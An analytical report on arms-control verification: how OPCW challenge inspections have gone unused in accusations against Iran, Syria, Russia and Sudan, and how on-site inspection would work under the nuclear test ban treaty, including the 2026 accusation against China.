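The most recent training combined challenge inspections with investigations of alleged chemical attacks. Sixteen people attended a workshop in December 2024, and 13 inspectors practiced complex scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia in May 2025. Such training tests whether inspectors can take samples safely and keep a reliable record of who has handled them. It does not test how they would handle a hostile host or a long argument over a boundary, although 18 inspectors took a course in diplomatic negotiation in April 2025.

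### Readiness in 2026

Member states control much of the preparation, and they have been slow. OPCW reported the 2025 figures below, out of 193 members.

| Arrangement in place | Members, May 2019 | Members, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year visas issued or promised, or no visa needed | 135 | 144 |
| Points of entry named | 135 | 142 |
| Permanent clearance number for unscheduled aircraft | 47 | 51 |
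| Radio frequencies or a way to obtain them | 86 | 86 |

Seven more states named a point of entry in six years. At that rate, the remaining 51 would need more than 40 years. The OPCW was also still seeking agreements with governments to lend it aircraft at short notice. The lack of such agreements had split up the fictional team of 2002.

Keeping enough experienced inspectors is another difficulty. The 2002 scenario assumed an inspectorate of 200. The OPCW's budget decision for 2026 and 2027 set no number of inspectors and recorded only that members expected an "adequate" number (OPCW, 2025). It approved 210 routine industry inspections for 2026, almost the same as the 209 counted for 2011 (OPCW, 2012). Inspectors can normally serve at most seven years, so most of those who practiced in Thailand would have left by the end of 2018. In November 2024 member states authorized the OPCW to rehire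 former inspectors, and the OPCW reported a noticeable improvement in the sharing of skills.

Money became the OPCW's most urgent problem in late 2026. On November 23 its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that the organization was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. The United States, the largest contributor, had not paid its full share for the year, and Dallafior said the OPCW would pause operational activities in December to take stock. Reuters reported her speech and an email to staff in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch 2026). The United States had also halted funding for work to find and destroy chemical weapons, as Koblentz (2026) had warned a month earlier in *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

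The 2002 scenario included part of this problem. In it, a budget shortfall had left most inspectors without routine work and so free to travel, but the OPCW had no separate fund for a challenge inspection and had to take the money from future routine visits. The experts argued that members would have to find the money, because the treaty obliges the OPCW to carry out the inspection, and they suggested a contingency fund. A government that requested an inspection in December 2026 might likewise find inspectors available but little money to send them, and might have to offer a plane.

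## Iran, Syria, Russia and Sudan: accusations without a challenge inspection

Governments have publicly accused Iran, Syria, Russia and Sudan of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they pursued each accusation by other means. There is no sign that any member had requested a challenge inspection by early December 2026. When members met in The Hague that November, the response to an alleged stockpile of chlorine weapons in Sudan was still limited to written questions and an offer of technical help.

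The substitutes differ mainly in whose consent they need and what they can find out.

| Tool | Who sets it in motion | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification, under Article IX | Any member state | What the accused state says in reply, normally within ten days |
| Technical assistance visit | The state that holds the evidence | Which chemical is in the samples |
| Fact-finding mission | The OPCW's Director-General, with Syria's agreement | Whether an attack in Syria involved a toxic chemical |
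| Declaration assessment team | The Director-General, with Syria's agreement | What Syria left out of its official list of weapons and sites |
| Investigation and Identification Team | A vote of all member states in 2018 | Who carried out an attack in Syria |
| Inspections ordered by the Executive Council | A two-thirds vote of the council | What is happening at the sites the council names |

### Iran

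Iran joined the treaty in November 1997, nine years after the end of a war in which Iraq had attacked it with poison gas. In 1998 it told other members that it had developed its own chemical weapons late in the war and had given them up after the ceasefire. In reports to Congress, American intelligence agencies said Iran still had a stock of blister, blood and choking agents and was still trying to buy production technology. An American official, Stephen Rademaker, repeated the accusation to the full membership in April 2003, and Iran denied it.

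The United States never requested a challenge inspection of Iran, although such inspections were meant for finding hidden stockpiles. Its public reports listed types of agent but no building for inspectors to visit. In 2018, some two decades after the first accusations, the United States formally declared Iran in breach of the treaty. By then the charge had shifted towards incomplete declarations, including Iran's failure to declare chemical shells that it had allegedly given Libya in the 1980s and that inspectors were therefore unlikely to find in Iran.

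### Syria's special rules

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on September 14, 2013, less than four weeks after a sarin attack that killed more than 1,400 people, by the American government's count. The United States was threatening air strikes, and Russia urged its ally to join the treaty to avert them. Syria declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemical weapons, and the last of the declared weapons left the country in June 2014.

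The UN Security Council required Syria to give inspectors "immediate and unfettered access" to any site. The OPCW's council added that inspectors should visit any other site that a member state linked to its chemical weapons program, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. A government that suspected a Syrian site could therefore name it without making a formal challenge. On paper, this was stronger than a challenge inspection because inspectors did not face a 108-hour wait at the perimeter.

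In practice the inspectors relied mostly on what Syria told them. One inspector said the team had removed or destroyed everything it knew of, but that all its information had come from Syria. The declaration assessment team began looking for gaps in Syria's declaration in 2014 and identified 26 open issues, some involving large quantities of nerve agent and other weapons. Only seven had been resolved by March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

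Chlorine attacks continued, and in 2014 the OPCW created a fact-finding mission to investigate them. The treaty already had a procedure for investigating alleged use at the request of the state under attack. But Jonathan Greengarden observes in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that a government that uses chemical weapons on its own people won't ask for an investigation of itself.

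The mission's work on Douma shows how long this could take. The attack took place on April 7, 2018, and the team set out on April 12. Chlorine disperses quickly and leaves little trace, but explosives, poor security and a hostile crowd kept the team out of the town until about two weeks after the attack. Its final report appeared on March 1, 2019, almost 11 months after the attack, and concluded that someone had used a chemical containing reactive chlorine. The mission had no mandate to name the attacker.

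A joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations named attackers until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the treaty's members gave the OPCW its own team to identify attackers, again only for Syria. In January 2026 that team reported on an attack at Kafr Zeita on October 1, 2016, more than nine years earlier. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder on a cave system, injuring 35 people. The Assad government denied using chemical weapons throughout the war, and Russia supported it.

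### Barzah: 37 days' notice

Inspections ordered by the OPCW's Executive Council came closest to a challenge inspection. On November 11, 2016, the council voted to have inspectors visit the Barzah research center near Damascus twice a year and gave them the right to see every building and every room. Barzah belonged to a government agency that the US Treasury held responsible for developing Syria's unconventional weapons.

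The OPCW notified Syria on January 19, 2017, that a team would inspect Barzah on January 29. Two days before the team was due to deploy, Syria asked for a postponement because of security concerns. The inspectors arrived on February 25, 37 days after the notification. The ten days' warning in the original plan was already twice the five-day minimum timetable for a challenge inspection at an undeclared site. The team didn't inspect every area, and the OPCW's report didn't explain why.

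After another inspection in November 2017, the OPCW reported finding no listed chemicals in its samples and no activity that violated the treaty. On April 14, 2018, a week after the Douma attack, the United States, Britain and France bombed Barzah and two sites near Homs. The Pentagon said it had chosen all three for their part in chemical weapons work. Scientists from Barzah told reporters they had made medicines there, such as antivenom.

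The result may have been clean because Barzah had no role in chemical weapons work, or because Syria used the 37 days to empty it. The inspectors may also have been looking for the wrong thing, because chlorine is not on the treaty's lists. In November 2018, after the bombing, inspectors took a sample at Barzah that did contain a listed chemical. Years later, the OPCW was still asking the Assad government to explain it. The sample is weak evidence of what the building held when the missiles struck.

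### Should the coalition have asked first?

Greengarden argues that the United States should have requested a challenge inspection in Syria. He takes up a question from Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International, who asked why the United States didn't use the intelligence behind its choice of targets to request one. A challenge inspection would have given Syria days instead of weeks to hide evidence. Inspectors could have checked ventilation filters and soil for residues that are hard to remove, an American observer could have watched them work, and monitoring the exits would have made it harder to truck anything away. Greengarden also doubts that bombing achieved much, since Syrian aircraft were taking off again from the Shayrat air base within hours of an American strike there in 2017.

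On the treaty's timetable, a challenge inspection could just about have started before the strikes. Suppose the United States had filed a request at 8 a.m. on April 8, the morning after the attack, and the OPCW had notified Syria 12 hours later. A team could have landed on the morning of April 9, and Syria would have had to give it access to the site by 8 p.m. on April 13, a few hours before the missiles struck. The OPCW's actual team for Douma didn't leave until April 12, so a challenge team would probably have been a few days late too. The coalition might have had to postpone its strikes by about a week.

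Syria's allies would not have had the 31 votes needed to block the request. When the council ordered the Barzah inspections in 2016, only China, Iran, Russia and Sudan voted against.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. Syria could have refused to admit an American observer. Greengarden writes that monitoring the exits would have prevented Assad from moving weapons undetected, but a few trucks of gas cylinders could have left during the first day, before anyone had to log them.

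Chlorine is a bigger difficulty because drug makers use it. Greengarden accepts that chlorine cylinders at Barzah would have broken the treaty only if inspectors could show they were meant for weapons. Syria could also have prevented a test for chlorine by limiting the analysis of samples to listed chemicals.

One of the sites near Homs would have been a better choice for a challenge inspection than Barzah. American officials associated the complex there with sarin, which has no peaceful use and leaves lasting traces. In northern Iraq, a forensic team found residues of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village more than four years after Iraqi aircraft had bombed it. At Barzah, the inspectors already had a right to enter every room but lacked surprise, so the coalition might have gained nearly as much by pressing the OPCW to give less notice of its next visit.

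There was also a political risk. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, warned that if inspectors went into Syria and found nothing, Russia would use the result to discredit the OPCW. Greengarden doesn't think this was reason enough to forgo an inspection. But two inspections had already failed to find anything at Barzah, and a third with the same result would have made the bombing much harder to defend. That possibility was a good reason to send inspectors if the coalition wanted to find out what Barzah was for. But its stated aim was to respond to a chemical attack, and an inspection would not have punished anyone for it.

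The coalition would still have risked little by requesting a challenge inspection. A refusal would have put Syria in open breach of the treaty, unlike the postponement of a routine visit.

### What turned up after Assad fell

A new government took power in Syria on December 8, 2024, and invited the inspectors back. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(c)* (2025) describes the preceding period as "11 years of obstruction by the former regime". Between March 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW visited 20 of the more than 100 locations that may have been part of the weapons program, and samples from two of the 20 showed signs of chemical warfare agents. In August 2026 its teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the old government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical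 Weapons* (2026).

So Syria had undeclared weapons for a challenge inspection to find. It is less clear whether any accuser knew where to look, since the OPCW learned of some locations only when experts from the old program began to talk about them.

Evidence can disappear during a long notice period even when the host is cooperating. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised Syria's new government to leave them in place, and both sides postponed a visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors reached the base on January 27, 2026, they learned that the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the next day that the cylinders had been removed on December 24 and reportedly destroyed at a local scrapyard, where the inspectors saw parts that might have come from them. Syria opened an investigation.

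A five-day deadline might have saved the cylinders, but it would not have made the road safe. Other members evidently did not see the loss as a sign of bad faith. On July 9, 2026, the council agreed by consensus to restore the rights Syria had lost in April 2021, according to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (2026) by Fadel Abdulghany, a Syrian human rights advocate. Sixty-seven states sponsored the decision.

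### Russia: poisonings and tear gas

On March 4, 2018, the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter fell ill in Salisbury, England, from a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists developed. Britain accused Russia and asked the OPCW for technical assistance. The OPCW took its own samples and on April 12, 39 days after the attack, confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. It did not say who had made or used it.

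Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after contact with the same agent. Stephen Lillie of the British Foreign Office held Russia responsible for her death in his *Statement to the 109th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2025). Russia denies involvement. It used Article IX to send Britain written questions about the case, and was still circulating diplomatic notes on Salisbury in February 2026.

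States responded in a similar way to the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. He collapsed on a flight in August 2020, German doctors found signs of a Novichok, and Germany asked the OPCW for technical assistance. The OPCW confirmed the finding that October. A year later, 45 states put written questions to Russia under Article IX, and Russia replied largely with questions of its own.

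Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. On February 14, 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his remains contained epibatidine, a poison first found in a South American frog. Russia rejected the accusation. The five governments wrote to the OPCW, whose head replied on March 2 that any chemical used to kill through its toxicity counts as a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

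A challenge inspection would have added little to either case. The accusers already had the best evidence, which was in blood and tissue samples. The open question was who had ordered and carried out the poisonings. To answer it, inspectors would have needed to know which Russian laboratory to visit, and even there they would have needed luck, because a dose of nerve agent fits in a pocket and inspectors at the gate may not search pockets.

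The accusations in Ukraine concern a much milder chemical, used on a much larger scale. The treaty lets police use tear gas but forbids armies from using it as a method of warfare. Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 breaches since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* of October 2025. The OPCW made three technical assistance visits at Ukraine's request and found CS, a common tear gas, in several battlefield samples. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

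Since a state may keep CS tear gas for its police, finding a warehouse full of it in Russia would have proved little. Ukraine wanted the OPCW to say who had used it. The UK government argued that the OPCW could do this under powers it already had, but the Director-General disagreed. The dispute was over a decision that member states had voted for in June 2018, which instructed the staff to identify attackers in Syria and also endorsed the value of independent investigations elsewhere. The Director-General read that endorsement as a statement of principle and said that naming attackers in any other country would take a further decision by member states.

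Russia asked for a technical assistance visit of its own on July 7, 2025. Eight months later, it was still discussing the legal and technical terms with the OPCW. These visits happen quickly when the host wants one and both sides agree on its purpose, as in Salisbury, but there is no deadline for resolving disagreements over terms.

### Sudan

The war between Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces began in April 2023. In May 2025 the United States announced that it had determined that Sudan's government used chemical weapons in 2024, and it imposed sanctions in June. Sudan denied the charge and set up a national committee to investigate.

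Benin, Chad, Guinea-Bissau and Mauritania had asked Sudan for clarification by that July. Sudan answered, and Lillie called on it to keep its promise of a thorough investigation. In October 2025 France 24 reported that aircraft had dropped barrels of chlorine on a military base and the al-Jaili oil refinery, both north of Khartoum, in September 2024. Britain welcomed talks between the United States and Sudan that month.

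In March 2026, the head of the OPCW told the council that he had still not received a "sufficiently substantiated request" to do more, which left the matter with governments. Sudan and the United States spent the summer arguing about evidence and procedure. Sudan told the UN Security Council that Washington had given no proof to the Sudanese embassy or the OPCW, and recalled earlier American claims about foreign weapons programs that had turned out to be unfounded (allAfrica's *Sudan Again Rejects U.S. Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026)). The State Department replied that a national committee could not replace an OPCW investigation, and Sudan rejected the remark (allAfrica's *Sudan Rejects U.S. Remarks On Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026)). Within days, however, Sudan said that it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW and had never meant the committee as a replacement (Asharq Al-Awsat's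 *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026)).

Much more specific accusations followed in September. The Washington Post described documents and images, supplied by Middle Eastern security officials, that pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions, shipments of chlorine originally intended for civilian use, and two sites where Sudan had allegedly made and tested weapons. The inspectors and intelligence officials the newspaper consulted found the material credible, but said only access to the sites and witnesses could establish whether the accusations were true.

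Former OPCW officials interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi for a separate report. Two described a military aircraft and barrel-like objects at the refinery, after which about 20 workers had trouble breathing. The officials called the evidence of exposure to toxic chemicals credible but did not conclude that the cause was a chemical weapon. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) summarizes both investigations.

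In October, Belgium complained at the OPCW that Sudan's replies did not match the gravity of the reports, according to Sky News Arabia's *5 دول تصعّد ضد بورتسودان داخل منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية* (2026). On November 23, Director-General Dallafior told the members' annual conference that the OPCW had offered Sudan technical assistance to investigate the alleged stockpile, and asked governments with relevant information to share it. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported the speech in *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). Sudan told the conference that its committee had begun checking the allegations. The Sudanese state news agency's account, carried in allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026), does not mention the OPCW's offer.

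Of the four countries, Sudan in late 2026 looks like the best fit for a challenge inspection. The accusation concerns a stockpile and particular sites, and the experts say they lack access. Chlorine would be less of an obstacle than at Barzah, because a cylinder of it may be for water treatment but a bomb filled with it has no civilian use. A formal request would also require the accuser to submit some evidence, which would answer Sudan's complaint that it has seen none.

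An inspection in Sudan would be difficult. Inspectors would be entering a country at war, and in Syria security concerns delayed them even under a friendly government. The OPCW is also short of money. Sudan may have moved the alleged weapons, since by early December it had had three months from the newspaper reports, and about 18 months from the American finding, to clear the two sites.

Sudan also sits on the Executive Council, having been elected in 2024 with the help of African states. On November 24, 2026, the conference approved a new group of African members that does not include Sudan, but the change takes effect only in May 2027. Until then, Sudan would learn of any request for a challenge inspection as soon as it was made, though it might not learn which site the inspectors meant to visit.

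## On-site inspection under the nuclear test ban treaty

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers of the time often could not distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union suspected that such visits would be a cover for spying. By early 1963 it was offering up to three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States was asking for seven, and the two never agreed on a number. The treaty that all three countries signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but not underground, where the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing for almost three more decades.

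The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has no inspection quota like the one both sides were bargaining over in 1963. A member may request an inspection whenever it has evidence of an explosion, but the inspection goes ahead only if 30 other governments vote for it.

### What a request must contain

Under Article IV of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), the sole purpose of an inspection is to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place and, as far as possible, who was responsible. A request for an inspection must rest on data from the International Monitoring System, technical information from the accuser's national technical means, or both. The monitoring system is a worldwide network of stations that record tremors, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactivity.

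This rule is narrower than the chemical treaty's. Seismic records, satellite pictures and air samples qualify, but a defector's story presumably does not. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) reports that some negotiators also wanted to exclude national technical means. They failed, but an accuser may still withhold its best data to avoid revealing how it got them, and other governments may distrust data they cannot check.

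The accuser should try to clear the matter up before requesting an inspection, though it doesn't have to. An accused state has 48 hours to answer a direct question. If the accuser asks through the Executive Council instead, the answer can take 96 hours, because the council has 24 hours to pass on the question and another 24 to pass back the answer. An accuser that went through the council before requesting an inspection might wait 13 days for inspectors to start work, instead of nine.

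Filing the request starts another round of questions. The head of the secretariat must inform the accused state within six hours and ask it for an explanation, which is due 72 hours later. The answer could therefore arrive as late as hour 78, leaving Council members 18 hours to study it, consult their capitals and vote.

The request also includes a map of the proposed inspection area, so the accused state knows from the first day where inspectors want to go. The drafters could be more open than those of the chemical treaty because a government can't remove the cavity that an underground nuclear explosion leaves in the rock, whereas it could empty a warehouse in nine days.

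### Thirty votes

The 30-vote threshold was a compromise. China wanted a two-thirds majority, or 34 of the council's 51 members, while other negotiators favored a simple majority of 26.

An accuser cannot get to 30 with the support of its own part of the world alone. The treaty divides the seats by region:

| Region | Seats |
|---|---|
| Africa | 10 |
| North America and Western Europe | 10 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 |
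| Southeast Asia, the Pacific and the Far East | 8 |
| Eastern Europe, including Russia | 7 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 7 |

An inspection request needs 30 votes on the 51-member council, four more than the members from Europe, North America and Latin America have combined. The accuser and the accused may speak but not vote. When both sit on the council, only 49 members can vote, so 20 governments can defeat the request by abstaining.

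The approval vote protects states from harassment, but it means governments must make the hardest political decision when the evidence is weakest. A government requests an inspection because data from remote sensors is inconclusive, and it must persuade 30 others before anyone has collected evidence on the ground.

A state that requests an inspection also takes a risk. If the council rejects the request as frivolous or abusive, it can make the state pay for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections and bar it from serving on the council for a time. The chemical treaty doesn't mention suspensions. A small state with one good seismic record and few allies might well decide not to request an inspection.

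### From the vote to the drill

If the council takes its full 96 hours, only two days remain before the six-day deadline for reaching the point of entry. The secretariat therefore has to start assembling people and equipment as soon as a valid request arrives, and must stop if the vote fails.

The next 72 hours are for preparation, and CTBTO's *Overview of an On-Site Inspection* divides them in half. In the first 36 hours, the team hands over its mandate, hears briefings, clears its equipment and travels to the inspection area. In the next 36, it sets up a base and gets ready to work. The search therefore begins at most nine days after the request.

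The initial period lasts up to 25 days from the council's approval, so five of those days may have passed before the search begins. During this period inspectors may fly over the area, inspect it visually, measure radiation, take samples and listen for aftershocks. They may not yet send their own shock waves into the ground or map its magnetism and gravity to find a hidden cavity.

By the end of the 25 days the team must submit a progress report. The default then shifts in the inspectors' favor, because the inspection continues unless 26 council members vote within 72 hours to stop it. If it continues, the team can use the wider range of techniques until day 60 after approval.

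Drilling into the suspected explosion site requires a separate vote with at least 26 in favor. Extending the inspection by up to 70 days, to a maximum of 130, requires the same. An accuser whose case depends on rock from the cavity must therefore win at least two votes, one to let inspectors into the country and one to let them drill.

### Why the evidence sets the pace

Speed matters because two kinds of evidence fade quickly, as CTBTO's *On-site inspection* explains. One is the small aftershocks that occur as the ground around an explosion keeps cracking and settling, which help a team find the right spot. After an earthquake, the number of aftershocks per day falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time that has passed. If an explosion's aftershocks follow the same pattern, the ninth day has about a ninth as many as the first.

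The other fading evidence is radioactive gas. Splitting atoms produces xenon-133, and neutrons from the explosion turn calcium in the surrounding rock into argon-37. Both gases are inert, so they can seep up through cracks without reacting with anything. Xenon-133 decays by half about every 5.25 days, and argon-37 about every 35 days.

The fraction of a gas that remains after *t* days is (1/2)<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>, where *T* is its half-life. After nine days, this is (1/2)<sup>9/5.25</sup>, or about 0.30, for xenon-133 and (1/2)<sup>9/35</sup>, or about 0.84, for argon-37. The table applies the same formula to the treaty's other deadlines, on the optimistic assumption that the accuser files its request on the day of the explosion.

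| Latest moment for each step | Days after request | Xenon-133 left | Argon-37 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council votes | 4 | 59% | 92% |
| Team reaches the point of entry | 6 | 45% | 89% |
| Search begins | 9 | 30% | 84% |
| Progress report | 29 | 2% | 56% |
| Inspection ends without extension | 64 | 0.02% | 28% |
| Inspection ends with full extension | 134 | practically none | 7% |

About 12 percent of the remaining xenon decays each day. A five-day limit like the chemical weapons treaty's would leave 52 percent of the original xenon at the start of the search, instead of 30 percent. The shorter limit would help, but a good detector might make up for the difference. A month's delay would be much worse, leaving about 2 percent.

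The percentages describe the gas that still exists, most of which may be trapped underground. The gas can take days or weeks to reach the surface, so a team that arrives very early might sample the soil before there is anything to find. Xenon-133 can also come from reactors and medical isotope plants. Argon-37 decays more slowly, so it is valuable later in an inspection, when more gas has had time to escape and little xenon is left.

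### Searching a thousand square kilometers

A test ban inspection starts from a seismic estimate of location that may be many kilometers off, whereas a chemical inspection starts from a site with a fence or a wall. The treaty therefore allows an inspection area of up to 1,000 square kilometers, no more than 50 kilometers across in any direction. That is about 350 times the size of the chemical complex in the 2002 exercise. In an area that large, even a full team of 40 would have 25 square kilometers to cover per inspector.

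The host has a right to managed access similar to the one in the chemical treaty, but the test ban treaty's Protocol limits how much ground it can close off. Each restricted site may cover at most 4 square kilometers, and all of them together may cover at most 50 square kilometers, which is 5 percent of the largest inspection area allowed.

A dishonest host could still use 4 square kilometers to keep inspectors away from a tunnel entrance and the ground above an explosion. Inspectors could place seismometers around the edge to record aftershocks, but the best places to sample soil gas might be inside.

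No state has to accept two inspections at once. A government that tested at two sites far apart could admit inspectors to one for up to 130 days, while nearly all the short-lived gas at the other decayed.

### Practice in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia

The United States and Russia, the governments with the most to hide from each other, began practicing inspections early. In October 1998, American and Russian specialists worked through an inspection scenario together at Snezhinsk, a closed Russian city with a nuclear weapons laboratory, according to *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise*.

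The CTBTO has since run three large field exercises. In 2008 it sent a team to the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and in 2014 more than 250 people from about 50 countries took part in an exercise in Jordan. The third took place in Namibia from October 10 to November 20, 2026. Summers and Bramnik, in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, list what inspectors could practice each time:

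| Technique | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 | Available for Namibia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening for aftershocks | Yes, 30 stations | Yes, 50 stations | Yes |
| Measuring radioactive xenon | No | Fully or in part, relying on member states' support | Yes |
| Measuring argon-37 | Demonstration only | Fully or in part, relying on member states' support | In a laboratory elsewhere; field equipment still in development |
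| Ground-penetrating radar | Limited | Yes | Yes |
| Drilling | No | No | As a concept only |

In 2008, the CTBTO could not properly test either of the gas measurements that justify its deadlines. By 2026 it had filled most of that gap, with the large exception of drilling, which may be the only way to get conclusive evidence once the gases have decayed. *CTBTO Integrated Field Exercise*, a paper by Federica Petrucci and colleagues that Open Nuclear Network summarizes, draws lessons from Kazakhstan and Jordan and recommends stronger logistics and better integration of data.

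The third exercise was originally planned for Sri Lanka in 2025, with more than 180 participants and about 120 tons of equipment (CTBTO, *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*, July 2023). The Namibian version was larger, with about 250 people, 150 metric tons of equipment and a base in the coastal town of Swakopmund (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). Hartman (2026) reported in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* that teams were searching about 900 square kilometers for sites the organizers had planted.

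Some participants played the inspectors, while others played the accused state or the states that had requested the inspection. Russian experts took part, as the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November. The organizers used no nuclear material. The exercise ended two weeks before this was written, in early December 2026, so its lessons are still to come.

These exercises test search methods better than they test the deadlines. By November 2025, almost 11 months before the exercise began, Namibia had confirmed that it would be the host (CTBTO, 2025), and part of the equipment came by sea. A real team would have to fly everything in within six days of a request. The organizers also partly controlled the pace, since they planned to speed up or disrupt the inspectors' work at chosen moments.

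### Why no state can request an inspection

The treaty's list of 44 states that must ratify it consists of those that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Any one of them can hold up the treaty for everyone. CTBTO (2026) counted nine missing ratifications that February:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it.
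- Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying that it was matching the American position.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

Seven of these nine states have nuclear weapons. Other states have continued to ratify the treaty, and Kommersant reported in September 2026 that a 179th had recently done so. But ratifications by states that aren't on the list don't bring inspections any closer. Russia blames the United States for the delay.

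The CTBTO can meanwhile operate its monitoring stations, and by February 2026 it had certified 307 of a planned 337. It can use them to detect a suspicious event, but it has no power to send inspectors to check.

### The accusation against China

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno of the US State Department told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on June 22, 2020. He said China had used *decoupling*, setting off a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock that reaches the surrounding rock. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, this was the first time the US had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory.

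China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Donald Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with others.

On February 17, DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw said a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away, at China's Lop Nur test site. He said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion," as quoted in WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

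The CTBTO was much less certain. Floyd had first said that its stations detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test on that day. On the day Yeaw spoke, Floyd added that they had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The statements are compatible because a tremor can be too small to classify. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 metric tons of TNT or more, Floyd said, and both events were far below that level, so the data could not establish their cause. He had made a stronger claim the previous October, reproduced in CTBTO (2025), that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet."

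NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could have come from either an explosion or a natural earthquake, and it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. It estimated the size at 3 to 15 tons of TNT, according to Osugi (2026) in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*.

If China did use decoupling, the explosion would have been larger than NORSAR estimated. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that decoupling in hard rock can reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. Multiplying NORSAR's estimate by those factors gives a range of 60 to 600 tons. The same study found that explosions of 100 tons and above could help a state improve its weapon designs. A signal this small therefore does not rule out a militarily useful test, although the calculation is not evidence that an explosion took place.

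An inspection might have settled the matter for much of that range. Chalmers and Wingo write that inspectors would now be highly likely to find evidence of an explosion above about 100 tons. A decoupled explosion would be harder to find than an ordinary one of the same size, because it breaks less rock and probably causes fewer aftershocks.

If the treaty had been in force and the United States had requested an inspection on the day of the event, inspectors would have started work by July 1, 2020, with about 30 percent of any xenon-133 left. But the United States would first have had to decide where to send them. The coordinates Floyd gave for the two events are almost 60 kilometers apart, too far for a single inspection area. Osugi notes that both are also well over 100 kilometers from the Lop Nur test site, where Yeaw placed the explosion. The signal was so weak that all these locations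 are uncertain, and a wrong choice would have wasted weeks.

The vote would have been another obstacle. When PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) examined the accusation in February, no other government had confirmed it. If US allies weren't willing to endorse it publicly, it seems unlikely that 30 council members would have done so within four days, based on a tremor that the CTBTO's experts could not explain.

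By the time of DiNanno's speech, more than five and a half years had passed, or almost 59 half-lives of argon-37. Even if the treaty had entered into force that day, the gas would have been useless as evidence. Inspectors would have had to find a cavity and drill for longer-lived traces, and drilling was the one major technique the CTBTO had never tried in a field exercise.

### The accusations against Russia

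The American accusations against Russia are older and less specific. In May 2019 Robert Ashley, then head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said Russia was probably not observing its testing moratorium in a way consistent with a "zero-yield" standard. Russia rejected the charge. Trump later accused both Russia and China of testing, and both deny it (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

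The dispute is partly about very small experiments. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion but doesn't define one. In the American interpretation, a state breaks the ban if it produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however little energy it releases. Such an experiment might release the energy of a few tens of kilograms of TNT, which the monitoring network would probably miss. It could also happen by accident, and Chalmers and Wingo cite declassified American intelligence about a Chinese experiment that went out of control in 1993.

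A right to inspect would have helped less here than in the Chinese case. An accuser must identify a particular event and place, and Ashley named neither. An explosion of a few kilograms is also thousands of times smaller than the 100 tons at which inspectors could expect to succeed. Instruments at the test site during the experiment would have a better chance of detecting it than a team arriving nine days later.

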